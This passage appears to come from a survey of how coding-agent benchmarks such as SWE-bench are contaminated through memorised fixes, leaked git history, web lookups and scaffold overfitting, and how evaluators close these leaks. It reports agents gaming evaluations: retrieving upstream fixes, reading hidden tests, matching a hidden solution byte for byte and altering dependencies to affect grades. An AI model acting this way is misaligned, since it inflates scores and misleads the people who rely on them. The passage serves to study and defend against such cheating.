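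Song reports that the score perfectly separates contaminated from genuine answers. However, the contaminated group is defined as the tasks that scored at least 0.6, so the separation is guaranteed. The formula also weights consistency heavily, since five identical patches score at least 0.5 even if they look nothing like the gold patch. The third flagged task scored 0.641 this way. Its patches were nearly identical to each other but had little in common with the gold patch, and they could not be applied to the code.

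A larger problem is that some fixes have only one natural form. The description of the username task that Gemini recited for OpenAI already contains the corrected pattern. Opus 4.6 was given the issue text, so a model that had never seen the task might also have written the same two-line change five times, quickly and without comment. Gemini's answer was convincing evidence of memorisation because Gemini was given only the task ID. Song's method would need a control group of equally small fixes from after the model's training cutoff.

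On the Astropy task from OpenAI's analysis, Opus 4.6 wrote five distinct solutions and the task scored 0.509, so Song treats the earlier finding as a false positive. That conclusion is too strong, because OpenAI tested Opus 4.5 and asked it to recite code, not solve the issue. Opus 4.6 may not have memorised the solution, or it may have memorised it but not use it when solving a problem. The second possibility matters for scaffold comparisons because two scaffolds may differ in how much memorised code they lead the model to use.

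### Revealing the issue piece by piece

The broadest figures come from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, a paper mainly about testing agents on rewritten repositories. In a preliminary experiment, human experts divided each Verified issue into small units of meaning and ordered them from broad to specific. The model first saw the task's ID and a few of the broad units, and then more in each round. It never saw the repository, the gold patch or the tests. After each round the experts compared its answer with the hidden reference and looked for task-specific content that the prompt had not yet supplied. They sorted the evidence into four levels:

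- no valid recall
- recall of the affected files or symbols (names of functions, classes and variables)
- recall of the logic of the repair
- recall of actual patch lines or details of the tests

The paper evaluates GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks (over 325 of 500) showed evidence of leakage, and more than 18% (over 90) reached the highest level.

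The 18% figure deserves more weight than the 65%. The lower levels include naming the right file, which the models in Liang and colleagues' study did on 60 to 76% of Verified tasks and about half of the newer ones. A model can name a file or function by knowing the project or guessing sensibly, and can work out the general idea of a repair in the same way once it has seen half of the issue. Familiarity and guessing are less likely to explain a line of the patch or a detail of a hidden test, though short fixes are again an exception.

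Gradual disclosure is better than a single prompt because it shows how little information a model needs before it recalls the rest. But the expert judges knew the answer, so they could easily mistake a lucky guess for recall, and the paper does not report how often they agreed with each other. It also reports no control, although the team had 110 tasks from March 2026, created after the models' release, which it used to check its rewritten repositories. Running the same disclosure on those tasks would have shown how many of the 65% and the 18% are false alarms.

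### Why recall does not measure the effect on a score

Even if a model can recite the fix for a task, this raises the score only if the agent uses the memory and would have failed without it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case where the recall looks real but the agent would probably have passed anyway. The model worked out a solution, built it and tested it, and only at the end seemed to recall the reference patch, down to its exact helper functions.

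Recall also does not guarantee a pass. Ding and colleagues compared tasks where a model's code overlapped with the original by more than half with the other tasks. The resolve rate on the high-overlap tasks was 0.6 points lower for Claude Fable 5, 9.6 points higher for Opus 5 and 5.3 points higher for Opus 4.8. With only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks per model, each difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a large benefit is still possible. The overlap measure also covers only the code the agent wrote, so an agent that copies half of a program and omits the rest can have a high overlap and still fail.

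Even a precise difference between recalled and other tasks would be hard to interpret, because models are more likely to reproduce short fixes exactly, and short fixes are often easier. The two tasks that Song's model resolved every time had short fixes, and its failure on the other seven reflects their difficulty more than the value of memory.

Anthropic tried to estimate the effect on the score more directly. A Claude-based auditor compared every submitted patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then dropped every task on which any model's attempt looked memorised. At its reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench variants. Mythos Preview had led Claude Opus 4.6 by 9.5 to 24.4 points, and that lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic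 concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

This is good evidence that copied patches account for only a small part of that lead. It is weaker evidence about memorisation in general, because comparing patches would not catch a model that has memorised which file to open or which unstated requirement the tests check. Anthropic also notes that Mythos Preview's pass rate stays about level as the flagged tasks are added back, while the older models' rates fall. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

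The effect on a scaffold gain is even harder to infer, because it depends on how much each scaffold relies on what the model has memorised. If a backbone can recall the fix for 18% of the tasks, the measured gain could be too low, too high or accurate. A probe would have to measure recall under each scaffold separately to distinguish these cases, but none of these studies compared two scaffolds on the same backbone.

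## Keeping answers out of the test environment and the scaffold

Even if a model never saw a fix in training, the agent may find it during the test. How often this run-time leakage happens depends partly on the scaffold, so two scaffolds with the same underlying model can benefit unequally. If leakage adds *l* points to a scaffold's score, the measured gain includes the difference l_new − l_old, just as it includes any difference in memorised points. Run-time leakage is easier to handle than memorisation because it usually leaves traces in the agent's logs and evaluators can block most of it.

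### Fixes stated in the issue

People who report a bug on GitHub sometimes include the corrected code, so the agent only has to copy it. Song cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, SWE-bench+, which manually checked the patches that had resolved SWE-bench tasks. For 32.67% of these patches, the solution was already in the issue text or the comments below it.

This figure probably overstates leakage in a standard run because, as Epoch AI notes, agents receive the issue description but not the comments. It is also a share of successful patches. Tasks with a leaked solution are easier, so they should be more common among successes than in the benchmark as a whole.

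Leaks in the issue text are the least likely to favour one scaffold, because every scaffold receives the same issue. They mostly shrink the measured gain, since both scaffolds resolve the affected tasks. An evaluator can find these leaks by comparing the lines a patch adds with the issue text, then drop the task or rewrite the issue. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* includes 18 tasks with instructions repaired for this reason. One task's original instructions specified which block of code to update inside a decryption function, and the new version specifies only which error the application must raise. Automatic checks for such leaks need human review. The engineers rejected 26 claims of solution leakage, more than for any other type of defect.

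### Later commits in the repository

Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with the project installed. The project's Git repository stores its history as commits, or saved changes. Resetting the project to its state before the fix restores the old files, but later commits can remain in the repository. An agent can search the full history for a commit that matches the issue and read the fix.

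SWE-bench's official containers still held some later commits because the code written to remove them missed some. Members of the SWE-bench team called this a simple bug. From a quick search, they thought that only recent models had exploited it, in a tiny fraction of runs, but they had no automatic way to check old logs. They then released containers without the later commits.

Not everyone switched to the fixed containers at once. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding-tool company Cursor was still using containers from before the fix when it tested for leaks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model, confirms the bug and describes switching to the new containers. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state which version of the containers they used.

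The MiMo team looked for this behaviour by counting history-search commands in the logs. This count shows attempts, but not whether the agent found or used anything. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, compared the output of each suspicious command with the submitted patch.

Evaluators close this route in two ways. Epoch AI deletes only the history after the issue in its runs of SWE-bench Verified, while Jain replaced the whole history with a single commit. A single commit is easier to get right, but it removes the older history, which developers use to find out why a line was written. A scaffold that searches old commits well would get no credit for it. For comparing scaffolds, it is better to delete only the later commits, along with every branch, tag and internal record that leads to them.

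Hiding the answer elsewhere in the container is riskier than keeping it out. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes moving the original repository history to a hidden location until grading, and warns that its fixes may be incomplete. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports that one agent found a second copy of the project containing the finished solution and the hidden tests. The agent ran those tests and checked that its own files matched the solution byte for byte.

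The safest arrangement is to add the hidden tests in a separate container, only after the agent has finished. This also stops an agent from gaining credit through changes outside its patch. In the original SWE-Bench Pro setup, some agents altered installed dependencies, which affected the grade but did not appear in their patches.

### Fixes on the web

An agent with network access can often find the upstream fix by searching for the issue's title or error message. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists what to look for in the logs: searches for exact issue titles or error strings, requests for a pull request's changed files, and downloaded patches that the agent then applies.

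*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports an audit of its early runs, in which agents could use the web. In 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had fetched the upstream fix. Of the scored trials that fetched it, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The 25-point difference is not a clean estimate of the benefit, because the two groups may contain different kinds of tasks. Claude models had fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials, so the leak would also have distorted comparisons between models. The paper discards all the web-enabled results.

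Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, found far less of this. Their benchmark covers questions about code, test writing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). Their evaluation software required internet access, so they searched the logs for signs that agents had looked up solutions. They found them in 4 of 210 trials, all with OpenAI models in the Codex scaffold, and all four failed.

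One likely reason for the difference is that engineers wrote new problem statements for SWE Atlas, so there is no public issue title to search for. The refactoring tasks also require much larger changes than SWE-bench fixes, and the two studies used different models. Lookups can still reveal answers on SWE Atlas, however. In a later audit, Luo and colleagues found a passing run on a test-writing task in which the agent had fetched the project's own test file and reproduced its structure and expected values.

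The number of lookups also overstates their effect on the score, since an agent may look up a fix that it could have written itself. Jain had a model audit 731 logs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix. When Jain removed the history and restricted the network, the resolve rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Successful runs with a retrieved fix made up about 55% of all tasks, so if they account for the whole drop, the agent needed the lookup in about a quarter of them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for one frontier model, which had copied the solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, a loss of about a third.

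That is still enough to change a ranking. Jain also tested models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model and reasoning setting | Open environment | Restricted environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
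| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 3 points in the open environment and trails it by more than 4 in the restricted one. Cursor has a commercial interest in these findings because it promotes its own non-public benchmark. However, the findings are more credible because Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro (20.7 points).

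### Why a search tool can inflate a scaffold gain

Suppose an old scaffold has no web access and resolves 60% of tasks. The new scaffold is identical except for a search tool, which finds the published fix on a random half of the tasks. If the agent passes 96% of the tasks where it finds the fix, as in the DeepSeek and Qwen trials, the new resolve rate is 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 60% = 78%. The measured gain is 18 percentage points, but the agent is no better at finding or repairing faults. The gain would disappear on a company's own unfixed bugs, which have no published fix.

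This can happen even when the scaffolds have the same tools. Jain found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. A scaffold developer might add that instruction for good reasons and see a higher score partly because the agent looked up more answers.

Cutting off the container's network stops downloads through the shell, but not a search tool that runs on the model provider's servers. A product with hosted search could still reach the fix, while mini-SWE-agent could not. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* therefore disables web tools that run outside the container and lets the container connect only to the model.

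Weaker restrictions are less reliable. *What Does a Harness Buy?* first put its offline rule in the prompt and later enforced it at the network level. The Center for AI Safety blocks a list of GitHub addresses, but copies of the answers exist elsewhere. One agent in Jain's audit found a mirror of SWE-bench that showed the hidden tests and the gold patch. It is safer to block everything and then allow only what the task needs. Even package registries, which Jain allowed, can expose the answer, because a later release of the project contains the fix. Evaluators can avoid this by installing the dependencies in advance or offering only package versions from before the fix.

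An offline test does not measure the benefit of a scaffold that searches the web well. Developers use the web to read documentation, and such a scaffold is more useful in practice. A team that wants to measure this benefit needs tasks whose fixes are not online.

### Checking that the leaks are closed

Blocking one route to an answer may leave others open. Luo and colleagues describe a SWE-bench Pro task where a repair had removed the fix from the history. When they replayed the original command, it failed as intended. But a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere in the container, and one of seven attempts in new runs read it. After they removed the copy, no further attempt reached the protected content, and one passed legitimately. Evaluators should therefore run the agents again after a repair and read the new logs, including those from passing runs.

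The audit has to cover both scaffolds and the actual backbone, because results from other models may not carry over. Luo and colleagues counted a pass as a violation only if they could tell from the log how the agent had cheated, that it had done so knowingly, and that the cheating mattered to the grade. On matched sets of passed SWE-bench Pro tasks, the violation rate was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra. The runs did not all have the same access to the history and the network, so these rates are weak evidence of the models' own tendencies.

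An evaluator without logs can still compare the submitted patches with the gold patches. SWE-bench (2025) did this for its leaderboards. On average, 6.7% of a submission's patches on Verified contained the gold patch word for word, ignoring comments, and the highest normal rate was 13%. The maintainers now ask for an explanation when the rate exceeds 20%. One submission reached 78.7%, apparently because its developers had uploaded the wrong file, but its rate on the 500 tasks that counted was 3.2%.

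This check is easy to run and catches wholesale copying, but it misses fixes that the agent has reworded. It also cannot distinguish a looked-up fix from a memorised one, or from a short fix with only one natural form. The threshold is also generous, because 20% of Verified is 100 tasks, while a scaffold gain of 3 points is only 15 tasks.

### When the scaffold has been fitted to the test

Information about the test can also reach the agent through the scaffold's design. Developers often improve a scaffold by running it on a benchmark, reading the failures, changing the prompt and running it again. If they report the final score on the same 500 tasks, that score partly measures how well they have fitted the scaffold to those tasks.

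Some of the apparent improvement is luck. According to research cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, scores from repeated runs of an unchanged setup on Verified have a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. Suppose a team runs 20 equally good prompts once each and keeps the one that scores highest. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the winning score will be about 2.8 points above the true rate on average. Rerunning the winning prompt would remove this error.

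Rerunning the same tasks would not reveal that a prompt works only on those tasks. For example, a developer might notice several failures in Django's database code and add advice about that code to the prompt. Because Verified has so many Django tasks, the advice could raise the score on every run without helping a user with a different project. Warning signs include prompts that mention particular repositories, file paths or error messages from the benchmark.

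Benchmark-specific work can greatly affect a score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects the scaffold to the benchmark) and 73.4% with the full one. A poor adapter can stop a good scaffold from working properly, so this gap is not necessarily overfitting. But a team that put more effort into its own scaffold's adapter than into its competitor's could report a large gain that users would never see.

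Scaffolds that save notes between tasks can also leak answers. SWE-bench takes many tasks from the same repository at different dates, and the later versions of the code contain the fixes for earlier tasks. If the agent works on a 2021 version of Django and saves notes about the code, those notes may help it with a task from 2019. Notes about which attempts passed the hidden tests would be an even more direct leak. Evaluators should check the logs to see what the agent reads from memory at the start of a task. The simplest remedy is to clear the memory before each task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* did this by giving Claude Code a fresh configuration directory for each trial. To test the memory itself, a team can fill it on other tasks and freeze it before the test.

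The risk is greatest for a scaffold that rewrites its own prompts or code and keeps the changes that raise its benchmark score. It can try far more versions than a human developer, and it will keep a change that exploits a leak as readily as one that improves debugging. The MiMo team found that Qwen3-32B tended to look up future commits when they trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, in containers that still had the history bug. That experiment changed the model rather than the scaffold, but a self-rewriting scaffold faces similar pressure.

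### Keeping development and test tasks apart

Using separate tasks for development and testing fixes all three problems. The team can tune prompts, fill memory stores and let the scaffold rewrite itself on the development set. It then freezes everything, including the settings, and runs the old and new scaffolds on the test set. If the new scaffold gains 8 points on the development tasks and 2 on the test tasks, the team should report 2 points as the gain and 8 as the result of tuning.

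The development and test sets should come from different repositories. A random split of Verified would put Django tasks in both, so advice specific to Django would still raise the test score. A team could instead develop on Django and test on the other eleven repositories, which contain slightly more than half of the tasks. The 1,794 SWE-bench tasks outside Verified are also available for development, but they come from the same twelve repositories, so using them protects against fitting to individual test tasks but not to projects.

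A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team changes the scaffold after a disappointing result and tests again on the same tasks, those tasks have become part of development. A credible report therefore states how many versions the team ran on the test set. Keeping the tasks private can also limit the number of attempts.

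## Choosing tasks the model cannot have seen

A separate test set prevents tuning to the test, but it does not help if the fixes were in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified also has almost no room left for a better scaffold to improve the score. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent resolved 97.0% of its tasks, so a new scaffold with that model could gain at most 3 points.

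To measure a scaffold gain without memorisation, a team needs tasks that the model did not see in training. It can collect issues that postdate the training data, use tasks that their owners keep private, or have engineers write new ones. Collecting issues automatically takes little work, but the tasks vary in quality and soon fall within the training period of newer models. Private and newly written tasks can stay unseen for longer, but they take far more expert work, and outsiders can't inspect most of them.

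### Collecting new issues automatically

SWE-rebench turns recent GitHub issues into tasks without human labour. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe a pipeline with four stages:

- Collection: They downloaded about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories. They kept merged pull requests that resolve one issue in a mostly Python project, add or change tests, and touch 1 to 15 files. About 153,400 candidates remained.
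- Installation: A language model read each project's setup files, wrote up to three installation recipes and used the error logs to correct those that failed. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.
- Verification: The pipeline ran the tests before and after the human-written fix. It kept a task only if the fix made the failing tests pass and broke nothing else.
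- Quality labels: A model trained on the human annotations from Verified predicted whether the issue is clear, whether the tests are fair and how hard the task is.

The result was 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories, of which 294 formed the first benchmark.

The quality labels are the weakest part. On 413 validation examples, the model's labels for issue clarity were 79% accurate, but the correct label was the same for 329 of them, so always giving that label would have been 80% accurate. The model's labels for test fairness were 67% accurate. Some unsolvable tasks therefore probably remain, and they shrink the measured scaffold gain because both scaffolds fail them.

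The SWE-rebench team runs all the evaluations for its leaderboard itself. Every model works in the same minimal scaffold, with identical prompts, a context limit of 128,000 tokens and the generation settings the model's developer recommends. Each model attempts the full benchmark five times, and the leaderboard gives the average and its standard error. It also marks results that include issues older than the model's release.

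The SWE-rebench leaderboard uses a fixed scaffold, so it is mainly useful for comparing models. The exception is Claude Code, which the team runs alongside the standard scaffold. On 48 tasks from January 2026, according to the news site AI-Radar, Opus 4.6 resolved 52.9% in Claude Code and 51.7% in the standard scaffold. Over five runs, that is 127 successes against 124, a difference too small to be evidence of a scaffold gain. The two entries may also have used different models. In late 2025, the SWE-rebench team suggested that Claude Code's ranking might reflect its use of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for some actions.

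Monthly batches are too small to measure most scaffold gains, and the SWE-rebench team has since moved to larger ones. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes an update with 110 new tasks from March to May 2026. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks in the full collection as of late June, grouped into monthly sets.

Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live takes a similar approach. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used an agent to install each project in a container, run its tests and try again if they failed. The agent could install only package versions released before the task's date, because newer versions often break old code. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025.

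Zhang and colleagues also compared scaffolds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands resolved 19.25% of the full set and SWE-agent resolved 17.13%, a difference of 2.1 points. With GPT-4.1, on a 300-task subset, SWE-agent led OpenHands by 5 points. Zhang and colleagues did not run both scaffolds on Verified under the same settings, so their results do not show whether either difference would be larger or smaller on exposed tasks.

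### The same agent on old and new tasks

Both teams did run the same scaffold and model on Verified and on newer tasks. The OpenHands row comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Badertdinov and colleagues, who used tasks from March and April 2025:

| Scaffold and model | Verified | Newer tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% | 24.0 |
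| SWE-rebench scaffold, DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
| SWE-rebench scaffold, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| SWE-rebench scaffold, Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| SWE-rebench scaffold, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| SWE-rebench scaffold, Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |

The differences between the two DeepSeek versions on the newer tasks are too uncertain to show that the March version had learned more about Verified in particular. The March version led by 4.5 points on Verified and trailed by 0.6 on the newer tasks, which would fit that explanation, but it led by 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025. The differences on the newer tasks each have a standard error of about 1.7 points from reruns alone.

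Later leaderboards have prompted similar claims. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the six best models were within 1.3 points of each other on Verified but nearly 6 points apart on SWE-rebench, and treats this as a sign of contamination. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* gives the top six scores for February 2026 as 60.9% to 65.3%. On 57 tasks, that 4.4-point spread is a difference of two or three tasks. Strong models may also have similar scores on Verified because they all fail the same flawed tests.

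### Why a lower score does not prove memorisation

A model may score lower on a newer set than on Verified because it can no longer rely on memorised answers, but larger fixes could also lower the score. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes change only one or two lines (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*), whereas the median fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 24 lines in two files.

Fix size strongly affects the resolve rate. On SWE-bench-Live, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of the tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in one file, which is higher than its overall score on Verified. It resolved fewer than 10% of the tasks whose fix spans three or more files or over 100 lines. Fix size therefore probably explains much of the 24-point drop from Verified to SWE-bench-Live, but the share is unknown because Zhang and colleagues do not break down the Verified score by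 fix size.

Test quality differs too. Human reviewers screened Verified for vague issues and unfair tests, while the newer sets rely on automatic checks. Tests that nobody has reviewed are more likely to reject a correct patch.

The newer sets also include less popular projects. To examine the effect, Zhang and colleagues separately scored the 216 tasks from repositories already in SWE-bench. The agent resolved 23.0% of these and 18.9% of the rest. The researchers see the difference as evidence of overfitting to the SWE-bench repositories, but it is within the margin of error of about 6 points. Even on those repositories, the agent scored 20 points below its Verified result, so the change of repositories explains little of the drop.

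SWE-bench-Live's tasks fall on both sides of November 2024, the training cutoff that Prathifkumar and colleagues give for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's score was fairly stable from quarter to quarter, with a small dip in late 2024 and a recovery in early 2025. If the model benefited much from any fix that was public before the cutoff, its score should have fallen for later issues. Verified could still be a special case, because its fixes have been online for years and many other datasets contain copies of them.

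Other studies disagree about whether newer issues are harder for agents. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents fixed 65.9% of the bugs reported more than four years before the model's release, but only 46.7% of those from the final year, when they did not have to build on their own earlier fixes. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the older bugs may simply have been easier. When agents did have to build on their earlier fixes, the success rate fell by more than 16 points between old and new bugs, both with and without a memory. Adding the memory changed the success rate by less than 2 points in every age group. So a comparison of scaffolds can come out much the same on old and new tasks even when the overall success rate falls.

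*Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found the opposite trend, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro doing better on compiler bugs fixed after their release than on earlier ones, possibly because fewer of the later bugs were of medium or high difficulty. Expert reviewers also rejected every mini-SWE-agent patch that had passed the tests, so weak tests had inflated its score on both old and new bugs.

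Scores on two sets of fresh tasks can differ as much as scores on an old set and a new one. On SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% in January 2026 and 65.3% in February. The tasks had changed, and the February update had also removed an 80-step limit on each run.

### Matching old tasks with new ones

The usual control compares old and new tasks that are otherwise alike. A team can take issues opened in the same repository before and after the model's training cutoff, then match them on the number of files and lines in the fix, the length of the issue and the quality of the tests.

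*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested for memorisation in agents that look for security bugs. It matched bugs by project and type, gave each matched group a fixed weight, and compared how many bugs from before and after its cutoff each model found. The results were inconclusive for all five models. Matching discards every task without a counterpart, which leaves wide margins of error, so these results do not rule out memorisation.

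The difference between scores on tasks from before and after a model's cutoff can also vary with task difficulty. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover published scientific findings. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the model's cutoff and 42.1 on later ones. Among medium and hard tasks, it scored higher on the later ones, and the study found no consistent advantage for older tasks.

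*PROBE* (2026) tests for contamination using the order in which maintainers fixed the bugs in each repository. If an agent finds more of the bugs that were fixed early, it may have seen those fixes in training. No such pattern appeared, but the test can detect contamination only if the model's training cutoff falls between the first fix and the last, because training data that covers all of the fixes or none of them gives no contrast between early and late ones.

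Another useful control is an older model whose training data ends before both sets of tasks were published. Suppose this model drops from 40% on the old tasks to 30% on the new ones, while the model under test drops from 60% to 42%. Difficulty explains about 10 of the 18 points, and memorisation could explain the other 8. This assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true.

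A scaffold developer often doesn't need to match tasks by difficulty. If both scaffolds run on the same clean tasks with the same backbone, the tasks are equally hard for both, and the difference in scores is a valid scaffold gain for those tasks. Matching becomes necessary when the developer wants to attribute the difference between the exposed and clean gains to memorisation. It also helps when the clean tasks are much harder than users' work, since a scaffold may help more with one than the other.

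### What a cutoff date cannot guarantee

Choosing tasks created after a model's training cutoff ensures the model has not seen them only if the cutoff date is right, and some vendors do not publish one. *PROBE* found no published cutoff for GLM 5.3 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. SWE-rebench uses the model's release date, which is safer but excludes months of tasks the model may not have seen.

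Even a published cutoff date may cover only the main training data, while later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, use newer material. Fresh benchmark tasks are well suited to those stages, and Badertdinov and colleagues released their 21,336 tasks partly for that purpose. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained on a mixture that included SWE-rebench tasks. It checked for overlap with Verified by repository as well as by task ID, because its sources name tasks differently and the IDs of identical tasks would not match. Flask was the only shared repository, and its one training task was not in Verified.

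*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a vendor may have private access to material before it becomes public, so a public date after the cutoff does not rule out exposure. It also warns against using a repository's creation date, since an issue may appear there years later. The merge date can make a fix look newer than it is, because a contributor may have posted it publicly long before the maintainers accepted it. The safest rule is to use only issues opened after the cutoff.

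Even if the cutoff date is correct, the model will have trained on earlier code from well-known projects, so post-cutoff tasks from those projects do not show how a scaffold performs on a company's private code.

Fresh task sets also age quickly. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* had no post-cutoff bugs for its Opus and Grok models, whose training data runs through June 2026. For the same reason, none of the 860 SWE-rebench tasks available in late June is reliably clean for those models. The first SWE-bench-Live tasks, from 2024, are now useful mainly as exposed tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends deciding for each model which tasks are clean and storing that split with every result, so that a team can recalculate if more accurate dates become available.

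Scaffold teams, unlike model developers, can use an older backbone with an earlier training cutoff, which leaves many more tasks that the model cannot have seen. However, a scaffold that helps an older model may not help the current one.

### Private tasks and SWE-bench Pro

Keeping tasks private avoids the dependence on dates, as long as the code itself has never been public. Deng and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, divided the 1,865 tasks of SWE-bench Pro into three sets:

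| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks to check for overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from start-ups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

The tasks are larger than those in Verified, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files. Engineers rewrote the issues and listed the behaviour and function names that the tests require.

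For the public and held-out sets, Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. They expected these licences to discourage vendors from training on the code. This safeguard is weak because the code is still online and people copy it. *AgentSeal*, an audit of the public set, found text from the gold patches of 234 tasks in repositories other than the original. Those copies are undated and may include forks or later benchmark datasets, so they show that the fixes were available but don't establish that a model trained on them. The held-out tasks are private, but their repositories and fixes are public, so the commercial code is the only code that was never public.

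Models scored much lower on the commercial set, but the size of the gap is unclear. GPT-5 resolved 15.7% of the commercial tasks. On the public set, it resolved 41.8% in the main results and 25.9% with a $2 limit per task. Deng and colleagues do not state which budget applied to the commercial runs, so the gap could be about 26 points or about 10. The codebases also differ in size, language and documentation, and comparing them has the same problems as comparing old and new tasks.

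OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, partly because contamination was rarer there than on Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit of the public set, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of the full set), while a separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The main faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions and tests that accept incomplete fixes.

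By then, the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken 30% of tasks had all been impossible to pass, no agent could have scored much above 70%. Some agents must therefore have passed broken tasks, either because the tests were too lenient or because the agents guessed, remembered or looked up the missing details. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the commit history.

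Repairing a benchmark takes a lot of work. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flagged tasks. For each corrected instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the fix had to write a solution that passed the hidden tests. The 642 remaining tasks are better specified, but Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code fails only four of them. The set leaves a scaffold built around a frontier model as little room for improvement as Verified does.

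### Tasks written for the benchmark

A model cannot have memorised a fix that nobody has published. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in 100 tasks across 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. Engineers who know the projects wrote the requests and their own reference solutions, and could not use bugs that already had a public fix. Vrdoljak and colleagues published 24 of the tasks and kept 76 private.

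They also checked whether an author had unknowingly repeated an existing task. They compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets by task ID, code version, and the meaning of the text and code. A language model reviewed the closest pairs and found no duplicates, although a minority of tasks involved the same component as a public task.

Writing such tasks is slow. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final 100 tasks come from only 17 of them. Each author first had a draft approved, then built the environment, solution and grader, and ran the task five times with Claude Opus 5. Almost half of the tasks also include trial patches that the grader must judge correctly, such as a valid alternative solution or an attempt to cheat.

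Of the seven models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%, and the lowest scored 32.2%. The graders give partial credit, so these scores are not resolve rates. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs. The difference between these scores and those on Verified also can't be used to measure memorisation, because Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that are difficult for current models.

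The benchmark leaves plenty of room for a scaffold to improve scores, but it has only 100 tasks, so the choice of tasks gives each model's score an uncertainty of 3.3 to 5.5 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran every model in one evaluation platform, with each vendor's own style of tools, so they report no scaffold gains. The projects are public, so the models may know the surrounding code well even though they have never seen the requested change.

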